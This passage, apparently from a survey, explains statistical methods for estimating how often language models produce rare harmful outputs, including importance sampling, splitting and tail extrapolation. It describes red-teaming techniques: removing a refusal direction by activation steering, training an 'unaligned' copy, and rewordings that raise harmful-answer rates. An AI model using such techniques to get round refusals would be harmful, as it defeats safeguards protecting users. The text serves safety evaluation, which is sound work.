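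The best method therefore depends on how much each kind of error matters. Parulekar and Liu's method, which applies splitting to activations, was less biased than QLD and usually did best when underestimates and overestimates counted equally. QLD did better when underestimates counted for much more, because it tended to overestimate. The true values are also noisy for the rarest tokens, since a token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

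### Why real prompts have no known probability

Wu and Hilton could calculate the importance weights because they had defined the input distribution themselves. The probability of an input was the product of the listed frequencies of its tokens. Nobody has such a formula for the messages that people send to a chatbot. A log of last month's traffic is a sample from the reference distribution, but it doesn't give the probability of a new message written by an attacking model, because most messages longer than a few words appear in the log once or never.

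Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if the evaluator can compute the required ratios, p(x)/q(x). For a prompt x that an investigator model wrote, q(x) is the chance that the investigator would write it, and p(x) is the chance that a user would send it. The evaluator may know q(x) but not p(x), and this is the main obstacle to turning adversarial search into measurement.

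One way around this is to model users' messages with a language model. A model trained on real messages assigns a probability to any text, and Wu and Hilton suggest using such a generative model as the input distribution. The resulting rate applies to the generative model's messages, and it will match real use only if that model is accurate about unusual messages, which have the fewest examples in its training data. The alternative is to sample stored conversations with weights, as is done with filters, which requires no formula for p(x).

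Developers of self-driving cars had an easier version of this problem, because a few numbers can describe a traffic scenario. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios Based on Importance Sampling Techniques* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2017) studied crashes in which another driver cuts in front of the automated car. The researchers fitted probability distributions to recorded lane changes by human drivers, including how close the other car was and how fast the gap was closing. They then simulated cut-ins from distributions skewed toward more dangerous values and weighted the outcomes to correct for the skew. By their estimate, 1,000 simulated miles exposed the car to as many challenging cut-ins as 2 to 20 million miles of ordinary driving.

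That is much less testing than the hundreds of millions of miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for road tests, but the result covers only one type of crash and depends on the fitted distributions being accurate for the most dangerous cut-ins. Under-coverage also remains a problem. If the car's software fails in an unexpected region, such as slow cut-ins at an odd angle, a proposal built around fast cut-ins may never sample that region.

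*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) warns that importance sampling on black-box systems can underestimate risk without any diagnostic showing it. Arief and colleagues therefore estimate an upper bound. They first learn a region large enough to contain all the failures, then use importance sampling to measure the probability of that whole region. The result may overestimate the risk, but missing a group of failures no longer causes an underestimate.

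Their guarantee assumes that making a scenario more dangerous in any respect never turns a crash into a safe outcome. If a cut-in at a certain distance and speed is safe, every cut-in that is farther away and slower is also safe. The evaluator can therefore rule out all scenarios milder than a known safe one and treat everything else as a possible failure. Text has no such order. A longer or politer request is not always safer than a short, rude one, so an evaluator can't rule out a group of prompts just because the model handled one of them well.

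### How often "safe" models give harmful answers

Rare answers to a fixed input are easier to handle because the target model gives p(y), the probability of answer y. The model assigns a probability to each token given the preceding text, and p(y) is the product of these probabilities.

Angell and colleagues first measured how much a test can miss by checking only one answer per request. They gave 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak, to five open models trained to refuse such requests. For each request, they compared the answer produced by always choosing the most likely token with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

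| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

*Effect of repeated sampling, as measured by Angell and colleagues.*

The right-hand column counts requests, so its figures can be high even when harmful answers are very rare. Repeated tries also multiply the grader's false alarms, as they do with attack success rates. If the grader wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, independently each time, those errors alone would put 63% of requests in that column. The 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B is some reassurance. If errors were spread evenly over the requests, a grader that wrongly flagged more than about two in 100,000 of that model's answers would have produced a higher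 figure. False alarms may be more common on other models' answers, so the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is less certain than the conclusion that one try misses many of the requests that can produce harmful answers.

### Steering a model toward harmful answers

Angell and colleagues used the target model with its refusals weakened as their proposal distribution. To weaken the refusals, they recorded the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests and took the difference between the two averages, which gives a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of that direction while the model writes makes it more likely to comply. This technique, activation steering, requires no training.

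Stronger steering produces harmful answers more often, but the original model is less likely to write those exact answers, so the weights become more uneven. To keep the proposal close to the target, the evaluator can mix the steered model's token probabilities with the target's at every step, or let the steered model write only the first few tokens and have the target finish the answer. After the switch, p and q are equal for every token, so the weight stops changing. Switching should work well when the opening words largely determine whether the model refuses. Angell and colleagues chose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point by trying random combinations on a tenth of the requests and picking the settings that best matched the weighted harmful answers.

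Mixing in the target model at every token gives limited protection against under-coverage. If the target has a 10% share in the mixture, the ratio for one token can't exceed 10, but these ratios multiply, so the weight of a 100-token answer can in principle reach 10¹⁰⁰. Choosing between the two models once per answer would cap the weight of the whole answer at 10.

The estimates from steered models generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues found similar reductions for flattery and made-up facts in response to ordinary questions, especially when the behavior was rare. These reductions are far smaller than the 11,000-fold reduction in the worked example, partly because they tested the method mostly on less rare behavior.

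The method's accuracy is unknown for rates below about one in 10,000. At that rate, 10,000 plain samples contain one harmful answer on average, so the reference is very rough. The comparison also left out requests where the reference was zero. Yet some published estimates are as low as five in a trillion. Such an estimate could be correct, or it could be too low because the 1,000 steered answers missed the harmful answers the target model is most likely to give.

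That uncertainty affects the study's most striking result, that small changes in wording moved the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective, and estimated the risk for every version. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in eight million when the request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 28% when it was for the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances.

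Plain sampling confirmed that the versions with the highest estimates produce harmful answers quickly. The lowest estimates cannot be checked this way, so under-coverage may have exaggerated some of the differences between versions. The examples also show the worst of 25 versions, which tends to overstate the risk, just as picking the best prompt from a search does. Even so, a request that looks safe in one wording can clearly be unsafe in another.

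The riskiest wordings account for most of the overall rate of harmful answers. If users choose equally among 25 wordings and one has a 28% chance of a harmful answer while the rest have practically none, the average is 1.1%. An evaluator who left out that wording would miss nearly all of the risk, even after measuring the original wording to within 10%. A limited budget is therefore better spent on rough estimates for many wordings than on a precise estimate for one. Evaluators can also use these rough estimates to forecast the worst case among untested requests.

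### Under-coverage in a real experiment

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested steered proposals in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, which introduced a rival method based on splitting. In one experiment, they had a small model continue a children's story and a classifier score the result for toxicity. They tuned the steered proposal for highly toxic stories, then reused the same samples with a lower threshold that also counted milder stories.

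| Stories that count as toxic | Reference rate per million | Estimate from steered samples | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 43.9 | 45.3 | +3% |
| Slightly lower threshold | 65.8 | 52.5 | −20% |
| Lower still | 122 | 77.9 | −36% |
| Lowest threshold | 289 | 121 | −58% |

*Estimates from one set of steered samples as Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story.*

The proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones that the wider definition added. Evaluators often revise a definition after reading the first results. If the revision adds cases, they should retune the proposal and draw new samples. A narrower definition is less of a problem because the old proposal already covers the remaining cases.

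Liu and colleagues also tested steering on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. For hate and harassment, the steered estimate averaged 2.1% against a reference of 3.8%, and for disinformation it was 1.8% against 2.6%. Plain sampling with the same budget of 1,024 answers would have been more accurate at such high rates. The steered samples contained harmful answers less often than the target model's own samples. The results are therefore weak evidence about how a well-tuned proposal would perform, but they show that an evaluator should check whether the proposal produces more failures than the target before relying on it.

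### Training a model to be the proposal

Steering needs examples of harmful answers to find the direction and tune the settings. For a behavior that occurs once in 100 million answers, there may be no examples. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the target model to produce the behavior. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, rewards the copy with a surrogate score that rises as the behavior becomes more likely, and which the method can calculate even when no failure has occurred. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the method strengthens or weakens this penalty according to the observed effective sample size (ESS).

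The surrogate doesn't have to match the behavior exactly. Suppose an agent fails by gaining special permissions and then deleting a database. A surrogate that rewards any delete command would also favor harmless attempts made without the permissions. These waste some samples, but the evaluator counts them as zero. A surrogate that rewards only one form of the command is worse, because the copy may never learn the others, which would make the estimate too low.

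To check their estimates, Yang and colleagues needed rare events whose true probability they could measure, so most of their tests measured how often a model uses a particular token within a passage of 10 to 50 tokens. At each step of an ordinary run, the model assigns that token some probability. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate from every run, so they did not have to wait for the token to appear. This made it practical to measure probabilities as low as one in a billion.

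For events in 50-token passages with a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, estimates for GPT-2 Small took about 1,100 samples from the trained copy to get within a factor of ten of the truth in 95% of repetitions. Plain sampling took about 92 million, or about 84,000 times as many. The reduction fell to about 950-fold once Yang and colleagues counted training. In this probability range, the reduction was above 800-fold at every passage length and level of accuracy they reported. Across all their single-token events with a probability between one in a billion and one in 10 million, including some on the larger Gemma-2, the median reduction was 5,670-fold.

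These gains are much larger than those from steering, but the events are rarer and much simpler. When the event was three particular words in any order, with a probability of about four in a million, the saving fell to a factor of 11. For the most common combination, at 0.7%, training made the method use almost 150 times as much compute as plain sampling. A word's own probability is the obvious surrogate for that word, but nobody has an equally good surrogate for encouraging a delusion. Accuracy is also modest. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for the rarest events were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true value.

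*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, a random walk through complete answers that favors those with a high score, much as MHIS does for inputs. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their single-token events, it worked for moderately rare ones but found no cases of events rarer than about one in 100,000. Re and colleagues reduced the variance of the method's estimates by a median of 12% without generating any new answers, by replacing part of each result with an average over the tokens the model could have chosen next. Even a reduction of this size would otherwise have taken about 900,000 more generations.

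### Long answers and access to the model

Importance weights become less stable as answers get longer, because each weight is a product over all the tokens. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the two models typically differ by about 10% per token. The effective share of the sample is then roughly

e^(−0.01 × number of tokens)

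This is 37% for 100 tokens but only about one in 22,000 for 1,000 tokens. The problem is worse for models that reason before answering, since the weight has to cover the reasoning as well as the answer. Switching back to the target model early avoids the problem if a few tokens decide the outcome. It is less likely to help with an agent that goes wrong after hours of work.

For conversations with several turns, Angell and colleagues suggest multiplying the weights of all the model's answers and having a second model play the user. This simulated user behaves the same way under p and q, so its probabilities cancel. The result still depends on whether the simulated user responds as real users would.

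The methods also differ in what the evaluator has to know about the model.

| Method | Access to the target model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| ITGIS and MHIS (Wu and Hilton) | Weights, to calculate gradients | Exact probability of every input |
| QLD (Wu and Hilton) | Final activations and output layer | A random sample of inputs |
| Steering (Angell and colleagues) | Weights and token probabilities | Examples of good and bad behavior |
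| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Weights and token probabilities | A surrogate for the behavior |

*What each method needs.*

A developer has all of this access for its own models, but an outside evaluator usually has it only for open-weight ones. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposals might need only the ability to start the model's answer and read its token probabilities. An evaluator could then write the first few words of a compliant answer, let the model continue, and weight the result by the probability that the model would have started that way itself. This wouldn't work with a service that returns only text, because the evaluator can't calculate p(y) for an answer the model would almost never give.

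## Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Unlike importance sampling, splitting doesn't need a proposal that produces the failure fairly often. The evaluator chooses a score that rises as behavior gets worse, such as a severity rating or the length of a runaway answer, and estimates how often samples pass a series of rising thresholds. Each threshold is moderately hard to reach from the one before, so each step needs few samples even if the final event is very rare.

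The idea comes from engineering, where, as Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, explain, the rare event is often the failure of a system designed to be highly reliable. Au and Beck (2001), in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation*, wrote the failure probability as a product of larger ones. Let F₁ be the event that the score passes the first threshold, F₂ the second, and so on up to Fₘ, the failure itself. A sample that passes one threshold has also passed all the lower ones, so

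**P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)**

A typical run has five steps:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the reference distribution and score the model's answers.
2. Keep the 100 inputs with the worst answers, and set the first threshold at the lowest score among them.
3. Make small random changes to these 100 until there are 1,000 inputs again, rejecting any change that takes the score back below the threshold.
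4. Repeat the second and third steps until at least a tenth of the current set shows the failure.
5. Multiply together one tenth for every threshold passed and the share of failures in the last set.

The changes in the third step have to preserve the reference distribution. If a changed input is half as probable as the original, the sampler accepts it only half the time. Without this rule, the inputs would drift toward whatever scores highest, as in adversarial search, and the product would no longer be a probability under the reference distribution. The evaluator therefore has to know the relative probabilities of inputs, which nobody knows for real users' messages. Applications to language models avoid the problem by inventing a distribution of prompts or by keeping the prompt fixed and varying the answer.

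Older forms of splitting required the user to set the thresholds in advance. Cérou and Guyader (2007), in *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation*, point out that this takes knowledge of the system that people don't always have. Their version, adaptive multilevel splitting, sets the thresholds from the samples instead. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats it and subset simulation as one method.

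### Six steps to one in a million

Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million, and six steps of one in ten lead to it. In the ideal case, all 1,000 samples at each step are independent. The relative variance of one step's estimate is then

(1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009

Relative variances approximately add when independent estimates are multiplied, so the total is 6 × 0.009 = 0.054, and the relative standard error is √0.054, or 23%. Plain sampling would need

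1 / (10⁻⁶ × 0.054) ≈ 18.5 million runs

for the same precision, about 3,000 times as many as the 6,000 used here.

The advantage of splitting grows as the failure gets rarer. If the probability falls from one in a million to one in a billion, plain sampling needs 1,000 times as many runs. Splitting needs nine steps instead of six, and 1.5 times as many runs per step to keep the same overall precision, so the total number of runs rises by a factor of only 1.5², or 2.25.

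Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) proved in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* that the estimate is unbiased if the algorithm can draw fresh independent samples above every threshold. Real samplers can't do this and instead start from copies of the survivors. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* notes that very few theoretical results cover that situation.

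### Stuck scores, near-copies and isolated failures

A copy that has changed only slightly adds little information. If 1,000 such samples are worth only 250 independent ones at each step after the first, the relative standard error in the example rises from 23% to 43%. That is still far better than plain sampling, but the method can lose its advantage if the samples become too alike. Yang and colleagues tried a related method that repeatedly copies the most promising partial answers. The copies concentrated on a few similar openings, and the method was on average slightly less efficient than plain sampling across ten rare tokens.

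Splitting also needs a score that distinguishes between harmless samples. If the score is 1 when an agent deletes important data and 0 otherwise, 1,000 harmless runs all score 0, and the evaluator can't tell which came closest to deleting it. The ideal score for an unfinished run would be the probability that it will end in failure. But Yang and colleagues point out that at the start of a run, this probability is the number the evaluator wants to estimate. Training a model to predict it requires examples of the failure, which the evaluator lacks because the failure is rare.

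A grader's severity ratings help only if they vary. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers are refusals with the lowest rating. The "worst" 100 then include 50 refusals chosen arbitrarily, so the threshold is the lowest rating, which every answer meets. The method has made no progress, but it still multiplies the estimate by one tenth. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that such ties can bias their estimates.

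The most dangerous problem is a failure that the sampler can't reach through small changes. Suppose angry messages make a model's answers gradually worse until some are abusive, while a certain malformed spreadsheet makes it abusive at once. After the first threshold, nearly all the surviving samples are angry messages. The sampler can't move from them to the spreadsheet in small steps, because messages close to the spreadsheet get harmless answers and are rejected. The final estimate covers only the angry messages but looks as precise as a correct one. OpenTURNS's *Subset sampling method*, the documentation for a statistical software library, mentions published counterexamples in which subset simulation fails to converge to the true failure probability. It advises analysts to use what they know about the system's physical behavior to avoid such errors.

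### Prompts that make a model run on

RARETRAP, a method by Eshra and colleagues, applies subset simulation to prompts and requires only the target model's replies. It creates its own prompt distribution by drawing 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and converting them into a string of 40 tokens, using a small open model's vocabulary. The string doesn't have to make sense, but its probability is known, and small changes to the 200 numbers produce related prompts, as splitting requires.

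Eshra and colleagues used it to estimate how often a model writes at least 20,000 tokens or repeats itself almost completely. Both behaviors waste computing power, and both have natural scores. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the three intermediate thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last set reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335%

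or about one prompt in 3,000. This took 3,700 evaluations, because each set after the first reuses its 100 survivors and adds 900 new prompts. With independent samples, the relative standard error would be about 17%, compared with 90% for plain sampling at the same cost.

RARETRAP first tests 200 random prompts. If at least 20 of them show the behavior, it reports that share and stops without splitting. This happened in 16 of the 40 tests on ten open models. The other 24 took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations and gave probabilities between 0.04% and 9%. For probabilities near 9%, plain sampling would have been at least as precise.

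Across ten open models with the same prompt distribution, the estimated chance of an overlong answer ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. Changing the small model that generates the prompts can affect the estimate nearly as much. For Qwen3.8-27B, this change lowered the estimated probability of extreme repetition from 5% to 0.09%. These probabilities are useful for comparing models on identical prompts or checking whether a fix has made the behavior rarer, but Eshra and colleagues say the probabilities do not estimate how common the behavior is in deployment.

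The tests on commercial models also measured effects from outside the models, such as safety filtering. A filter blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Sonnet 4.6, and blocked prompts can't produce long answers. By the fourth set, the blocked share had fallen to about 30% because the sampler had moved toward prompts that got through. For GPT-5.4, nearly every answer that reached the 20,000-token limit consisted entirely of hidden reasoning, so a user would have waited and received no visible text.

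In four configurations where plain sampling was practical, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within plain sampling's 95% interval. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these checks covered. None of their estimates is below one in 5,000, so the method has not yet been shown to work for one-in-a-million failures.

### Random walks through whole answers

Other methods keep the prompt fixed and search among the answers. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues use a random walk that cuts the current answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and then accepts or rejects the result. The acceptance rule favors high scores, so that the walk visits each answer y with a probability proportional to

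p(y) × e^(b × s(y))

where p(y) is the model's own probability for the answer, s(y) is the score, and b sets the strength of the bias. With b at zero, the walk samples the model's ordinary answers. Raising b in ten stages moves it gradually toward extreme ones, and a statistical technique from chemistry then combines all the stages and removes the bias. The method corrects with weights, as importance sampling does, but approaches the rare event in steps, as splitting does.

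Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, which had to continue a sentence about a rhinoceros in a forest. One score measured how difficult the text was to read. The answers rated hardest to read were often extremely repetitive, including one that repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times, and the model gave some of them a fairly high probability. A developer could use this finding to build a filter that needs little compute, since repetition is easy to detect before an answer is complete.

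The summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* for a 2026 machine learning conference reports that eight million answers were enough to study properties with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion, though nobody has checked a probability that small. Those answers used about as many tokens as four million plain samples, which contained few or no answers this extreme. Doubling the length of the walks changed some of the rarest estimates by almost their full value, but Dorman and colleagues consider them likely to have the right order of magnitude.

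Yang and colleagues then tested the method on five of the single-token events whose probabilities they had measured, using ten-token answers from GPT-2 Small. They guided the walk toward answers in which the model gave the token a high probability. With 128,000 answers per event, the estimate was within 3% for an event with a probability of one in 1,600 and 35% too low for one at 11 in a million. For the other three events, which had probabilities of 1.8 in a million or less, the walk never produced the token, so the estimate was zero. Yang and colleagues warn that such walks can pass the usual convergence checks and still miss the event.

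They attribute the zeros to how hard it is to reach isolated answers by rewriting endings. The bias may also have been too weak. The walk made a token found in 11 in a million ordinary answers only about six times as common. For a token found in 1.8 in a million, the same increase would produce only about one case among 128,000 answers, so finding none is unsurprising. Yang and colleagues used one schedule of biases for all five events without tuning it, so a stronger bias might have worked better. Readability is also an easier target, because every answer has a readability score and a new ending can improve it slightly. Dorman and colleagues say that a property most answers lack entirely needs a substitute measure that varies smoothly.

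### Moving effort between unfinished answers

Liu and colleagues apply splitting while the model is still writing, using Weighted Ensemble, a method from physical simulation. The method starts many answers at once, pauses them at regular checkpoints, and groups them by how likely each seems to end in the target behavior. Each group then gets about the same number of continuations. To do this, the method copies answers in small promising groups, drops some from large harmless ones, and adjusts the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

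Suppose there are 100 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and only two look likely to become toxic. After the checkpoint, 50 continuations start from those two and share their total weight of 0.02, so each has a weight of 0.0004. If five of them turn out toxic and no others do, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased no matter how badly the method forms its groups, though bad groups do make it less precise.

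Splitting a rare event into steps can make the estimate of its rate much less precise. In one test, the small model TinyStories-33M continued a story about a strange old cabinet, and plain sampling gave a rate of 12.4 toxic endings per million.

| How the method groups unfinished stories | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.18 |
| By toxicity so far | 0.38 |
| By the model's internal activations, then by toxicity | 1.01 to 2.16 |

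*Results for Weighted Ensemble from Liu and colleagues. A value of 2 means that plain sampling needs twice as many samples for the same precision.*

Grouping by toxicity alone was worse than not splitting. A story that will turn toxic often begins like any other, so early toxicity scores are mostly noise, and the method copies the wrong stories. The model's activations seem to contain earlier signs of how a story will end. Using them requires access to the model's internals but no extra training.

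Even the best version only halved the number of samples, far short of the 3,000-fold saving in the ideal example. Its estimates varied between runs by about 1.6 times the rate. Liu and colleagues also report that the average estimates differed from the reference by between 1%, for one activation-based version, and 73%, for random grouping. But these differences are weak evidence about which version is more accurate, because the reference rests on about 13 toxic stories in a million, which gives it a relative standard error of about 28%, and the averages over 40 runs are noisy too.

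For harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, splitting helped more when failures were rarer. With 1,024 answers per run, its estimates for hate and disinformation, where the failure rates were 3% to 4%, varied about as much as estimates from plain sampling would have. For requests about illegal goods, where the failure rate was 0.25%, its estimates varied less than half as much as those from plain sampling would have. This comparison rests on five runs, but it fits the theory that splitting helps little when failures are common.

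Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes. All its continuations come from the original model, so the existing samples also give unbiased estimates for the new definition. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold until more than six times as many stories counted as toxic, the estimate from one activation-based version stayed within 3% of the reference. At that threshold, the estimate from the steered samples described under importance sampling was 58% too low.

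### Splitting inside the model

Parulekar and Liu worked on Wu and Hilton's problem of estimating how often random inputs make a small model output a particular token. They split on the model's final activations, the numbers it uses to calculate a score for every token, rather than on prompts or answers. Their severity score is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so the model outputs the target when the severity score reaches zero.

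This margin solves the problem of the yes-or-no event because it measures how close any activation is to producing the token. Activations also vary continuously, so the sampler can change them by tiny amounts, which is impossible with text. The method records activations for a random sample of inputs and fits a probability distribution to them. It then runs the splitting steps on artificial activations drawn from that distribution, so it doesn't need to find an input that produces the token.

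The result is a probability under the fitted distribution, which may be wrong in the tails, where there is little data. Parulekar and Liu chose a distribution in which extreme values are more common than in a normal one, which greatly reduced errors during tuning. Some estimates were still far too low, especially for strings of hexadecimal characters, which they attribute to a poor fit in the tails. An artificial activation may also correspond to no possible input, so the method can count failures that can't happen. The largest model they tested had four layers, and each event was a single token, so the method is still far from measuring harmful behavior in a modern chatbot.

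### When an underestimate costs more

Comparing such methods requires a rule for how bad each error is. Suppose the true probability is one in a million. An estimate of one in 100,000 may cause a false alarm, while an estimate of one in ten million may let a dangerous model pass the evaluation. Squared error penalizes the first estimate 100 times more than the second, because it is further from the truth in absolute terms. A rule based on logarithms penalizes both equally but gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero, which many of the methods produce.

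Parulekar and Liu's rule lets the evaluator choose. For a true probability q and an estimate p,

**loss = q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, with t running from q to p**

The factor in front makes the loss from a tenfold error about the same for common and rare events. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets the balance between penalizing overestimates and underestimates. A larger α penalizes underestimates more heavily because it gives more weight to values of t near zero, which only an underestimate passes through.

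| Exponent | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (squared error) | 40.5 | 0.4 |
| α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| α = 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 |

*Loss for a tenfold error, calculated with ε = 0. The numbers are comparable only within a row.*

For every α, the loss is lowest when the estimate equals the true probability, so the rule never rewards deliberate exaggeration. But the choice of α can change which of two imperfect methods is better. Suppose one method's estimates are always ten times too high, while another's are right half the time and ten times too low the other half. At α = 1.5, the second method is better, with an average loss of 1.5 compared with 3.0 for the first. At α = 2, the first is better, with an average loss of 1.4 compared with 3.4 for the second.

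This is how Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method, QLD, which tends to overestimate, could outperform splitting in the experiments. At α = 1.5, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD did better because the splitting estimates varied more from token to token and some were far too low.

Parulekar and Liu conclude that cautious auditors of catastrophic risks may prefer a method that overestimates. An evaluator could also multiply a method's estimates by a safety factor. In the two-method example, tripling the second method's estimates would reduce its average loss to 0.7 at α = 1.5 and 0.8 at α = 2, which is lower than the first method's loss at both settings. To choose the factor, evaluators need to know how far the method's estimates tend to fall short, and they can learn this only from events common enough to count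 directly.

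## Extrapolating from the worst observed inputs

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 1,000 inputs, samples one answer to each and sees no failures. By itself, this result gives only the upper bound from the rule of three. But some of those inputs were probably much more likely to cause a failure than others. If the evaluator also measures each input's elicitation probability, the worst input might cause a failure once in 10,000 answers and the tenth worst once in a million. The evaluator can then use how quickly these probabilities rise toward the top of the ranking to estimate how high they would go among 100,000 inputs of the same kind.

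Jones and colleagues compare this extrapolation to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold the deeper water is. The evaluator doesn't need to find the inputs that fail most often.

### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into an elicitation score, using natural logarithms:

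ψ = −log(−log p)

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1% has a score of −1.53, and 50% has a score of 0.37. Every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so extending a line through the scores can never produce a probability above 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of inputs that score above ψ, known as the survival probability. The method assumes that among the highest scores, its logarithm falls along a straight line:

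**log S(ψ) = aψ + b**

Here a is negative, because fewer inputs reach higher scores. To find a and b, the evaluator takes the ten highest scores, assigns the i-th highest of m scores a survival probability of about i/m, and fits the line by ordinary least squares. The score that one input in n exceeds is then

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

and the corresponding elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

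The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, log S is nearly straight in the upper tail. Jones and colleagues expect this type partly by analogy with language model training, where the loss falls as a power of the amount of training. Drawing more queries is also like searching for a better result, so they suggest that the highest elicitation probability might follow a similar law. The analogy is loose, and the main evidence for the line is how well it forecasts.

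### A forecast from 1,000 inputs to 100,000

Suppose the fit to 1,000 inputs gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.52.

| One input in | Score on the line | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |

*A forecast from 1,000 inputs. The last two rows lie beyond the tested range.*

The probabilities in the table are 10 to the power of −6, −4, −2.67 and −1.78, so each tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies the exponent by two-thirds.

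Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three measures of risk:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among n inputs. For 100,000 inputs, the forecast is 1 in 60, or 1.7%.
- **Behavior frequency** is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 10%, the line gives one input in 2.6 million.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n inputs once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For 100,000 inputs, it is about 12%.

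The aggregate risk is much higher than the worst-query risk because many inputs with small elicitation probabilities add up. Aggregate risk is also the measure most closely tied to the overall failure rate, which in this example is about 1.3 per million answers. More than 90% of those failures would come from inputs rarer than one in 1,000, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the extrapolated part of the line.

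The worst-query risk varies by chance even if the line is exactly right. Among 100,000 new inputs, the highest elicitation probability would fall between 0.7% and 9% nine times out of ten. The line is also sensitive to the ten scores used to fit it. If it passed through one in 100,000 in the first row instead of one in a million, and the second row stayed the same, the forecast for 100,000 inputs would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%. The forecast would fall even though the tested inputs would be riskier, because their probabilities would rise more slowly toward the riskiest inputs.

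### Forecasts for 19 dangerous substances

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about ten chemical and nine biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out a fact about making or handling it. The researchers removed queries that already contained the key word of the answer and divided the rest into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

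The log-normal method, used for comparison, fits a normal distribution to all the elicitation scores in the test set and extrapolates from that instead, so the many ordinary queries determine the shape of the tail.

| Measure | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

*Average error in orders of magnitude, from Jones and colleagues. The aggregate risk forecasts used 1,000 test queries, and the other rows average over several test set sizes.*

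An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the log-normal fit. With 1,000 test queries, the typical error for worst-query risk fell to a factor of 16 to 29. The forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. If that figure and the average of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. So the method is usually informative but sometimes fails badly, and an evaluator with only one test set can't easily tell whether its forecast has failed.

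The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. These underestimates explain the large gap in the behavior frequency results, because a moderate underestimate of the highest scores leads to a very large underestimate of how many inputs cross a threshold.

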